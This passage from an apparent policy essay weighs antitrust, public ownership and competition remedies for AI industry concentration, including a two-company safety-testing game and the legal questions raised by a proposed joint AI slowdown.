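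Separation would also make compute thresholds easier to police. A cloud company with no models of its own would have little reason to hide a customer's training run, whereas Google trains its models in its own data centres. But the separated developers would still be just as eager to beat one another. A developer that built data centres only for itself might also escape a rule written for cloud companies.

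**Equal-access rules** are a milder alternative. A company could stay in both layers if it served its rivals on the same terms as its own products and published its prices. These rules are harder to enforce, because regulators have to detect subtle favouritism or rely on complaints from customers who fear offending their supplier. The rules would also need a safety exception, because otherwise a cloud provider might have to serve a developer it thought reckless.

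**Interoperability rules** make it easier to change suppliers, just as keeping the same number makes it easier to change phone companies. If models shared a software interface, a hospital could replace one company's model with another's without rebuilding its systems. A regulator could then suspend a dangerous model with less fear of disrupting the hospital.

Narechania and Sitaraman don't expect open models to change the market's structure on their own. Whoever runs an open model still needs chips, and often rents them from one of the big three cloud companies. Those companies can also profit from what others give away, as Amazon did when it based a database service on the open-source MongoDB.

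The model layer has since become more competitive. Sitaraman returned to the subject in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* after the Chinese company DeepSeek matched American models with far fewer resources. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, now describes three years of dynamism in general-purpose models but lasting risks elsewhere in the supply chain. The case for intervention is therefore stronger for chips and cloud computing than for models.

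### Public computers and common ownership

Narechania and Sitaraman want a public option for cloud computing, a service that the state provides alongside private ones. It would give researchers an alternative to private providers and put some pressure on private prices. They warn that a planned American research resource could instead use public money to rent computers from the dominant companies, strengthening them further.

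Switzerland has gone as far as building a public model, Apertus. Schneier praises its developers for using licensed data, public computers and hydropower. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

Apertus was trained with about a sixteenth of the computing power in California's threshold for a frontier model, so it is a useful alternative for many tasks but doesn't compete with the leading labs' models. That is still six times the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, which would therefore stop Switzerland, as well as the labs, from training another model of that size.

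Some of the outside remedies would change who owns AI. Cooperatives belong to the people who use them. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a research cloud that universities, non-profits and government would own and run together. O'Neill and colleagues would convert the leading labs into not-for-profit organisations under collective ownership. They also see a strong case for nationalising AI development, or for giving it to an international body like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

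OpenAI's history is a warning about the first of these ideas. It began as a non-profit in 2015, then created a commercial arm because it needed more money than donors would give. A nationalised lab would have public funds, but governments also race each other. O'Neill and colleagues quote the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, who finds it insane to let a start-up develop superintelligence. He wanted a government project largely so that the United States would develop it before China. An international laboratory could end that rivalry if all the major powers joined, but this would require much the same agreement as MIRI's treaty.

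### Two companies in a race

The hardest disagreement is about competition. Suppose two companies compete for $10 billion in profit. Each can run six months of safety tests or skip them. If both make the same choice, they split the profit equally. If only one skips the tests, it releases first and earns $8 billion, leaving $2 billion for the other. Each company that skips the tests adds a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost both companies $20 billion each.

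| Expected profit | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A $5bn, B $5bn | A $1bn, B $7bn |
| **A skips** | A $7bn, B $1bn | A $3bn, B $3bn |

A expects to earn $2 billion more by skipping the tests whether or not B skips them, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip the tests and expect to earn $3 billion each, although they would have earned $5 billion each if both had tested. If a disaster would also cost the public $1 trillion, the expected public loss is $100 billion.

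A single owner of both companies would test, because it would earn $10 billion with testing and $6 billion without. This is the safety argument for fewer developers, or for letting rivals coordinate. But if the tests cost $5 billion in total, the single owner would skip them, because it would save more than it expected to lose, and most of the $100 billion loss would still fall on other people. In the original example, a fine of more than $2 billion for skipping the tests would make both companies test while leaving them in competition. If the companies split the $5 billion cost equally, the fine would have to exceed $4.5 billion.

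Competition can also make products safer. Narechania and Sitaraman imagine a company that controls the market for cancer-diagnosis software and, with no serious rival, can charge more and spend less on accuracy. Hospitals would leave a less accurate product if they had an alternative, so competition helps with faults that customers notice and care about. It helps much less when the victim is a third party, as Hugging Face was in OpenAI's testing.

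Concentration also makes regulators' work harder. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that waiting to regulate gives AI companies time to entrench their political as well as economic power. In the example, a merger would stop the race but leave the regulator facing one company with all $10 billion to spend on lawyers and lobbyists.

### Permission to slow down together

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, including those that fix prices or limit output. They judge others by weighing their effects on competition, an approach called the rule of reason. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason to an agreement between labs to share methods for testing models, but an agreement to hold back new models looks more like a limit on output.

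A safety motive may not protect an agreement among competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that the court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of antitrust law.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver to let AI companies coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Sam Altman agreed to match Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators and said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). About a week later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business over an alleged agreement to slow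 AI down. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*) and alleged harm to paying subscribers (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Similar public statements don't prove an agreement, but the lawsuit shows why a company might want legal protection before discussing delays with a rival.

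Several kinds of protection are possible:

- Congress could pass an exemption. Senators had already sought a narrow one in the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.
- It could widen a 1993 law on joint research, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests. That law makes courts apply the rule of reason to joint research, and limits damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual triple, if the companies notify the government.
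- The Justice Department could review a specific plan and say whether it would sue. This is quicker than legislation but wouldn't stop consumers from suing.

Most of the antitrust experts on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption for joint safety work but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competitors. Another doubted that antitrust officials had the authority or expertise to trade off competition against safety. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

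People in both parties suspect the companies' motives. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made it; the leader has the most to gain if everyone stops where they are.

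Under an exempted pact, rivals would check one another, which is more oversight than a company checking itself. But the group would answer to nobody unless a public body approved the terms and monitored how the companies carried them out. A law imposing the delay would avoid this problem, since each company would be obeying the state and need no agreement with its rivals. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days could work this way, as could the draft SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth.

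### Institutions before ownership

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce their new research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change, and they put neither alignment nor ownership first. They observe that some of the industry's strongest critics share its chief executives' belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and that this belief leads those critics to concentrate on slowing the growth of AI's capabilities.

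Kapoor and colleagues treat alignment as one defence among many and call resilience the most neglected. They also want to reform institutions. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, slow clinical trials will hold back the benefits, so someone has to work out how to make them faster without making them less safe.

Kapoor and colleagues expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they need defences that work whoever owns the models. This helps if antitrust cases take years, but resilience of this kind can also leave market structure alone. A hospital with excellent defences against hackers may still have only three cloud companies to choose from. Institutional reform also needs legislators who can resist the industry, so concentrated ownership could delay the reforms that Kapoor and colleagues want most.

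### The free-market objection

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, complains in *AI Industrial Policy Schemes Create “Misalignment by Design”* (2026) that people increasingly invoke alignment to justify industrial policy and a larger welfare state. The piece announces a report by Wayne Crews that focuses on an OpenAI policy plan. Crews thinks a government that funds, regulates and buys from AI companies will make AI serve political priorities, and that subsidies and official standards could entrench the dominant companies.

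Narechania and Sitaraman also worry about entrenchment. They warn that public money, such as the $52.7 billion Congress committed to semiconductor programmes in 2022, can extend the advantage of leading companies. They would direct more of it to smaller companies, while Crews wants rules that constrain the government first.

The institute offers little evidence for blaming alignment. It criticises expanded unemployment benefits, wage support and public wealth funds, but these mainly address lost jobs and unequal gains from AI. Governments could want them even if every model did exactly what its developer intended. But Crews's concern about mixed roles applies to public wealth funds in particular. A fund that held shares in AI companies would give citizens part of the profits, but it would also give the government that regulates those companies a reason to want their share prices to rise.
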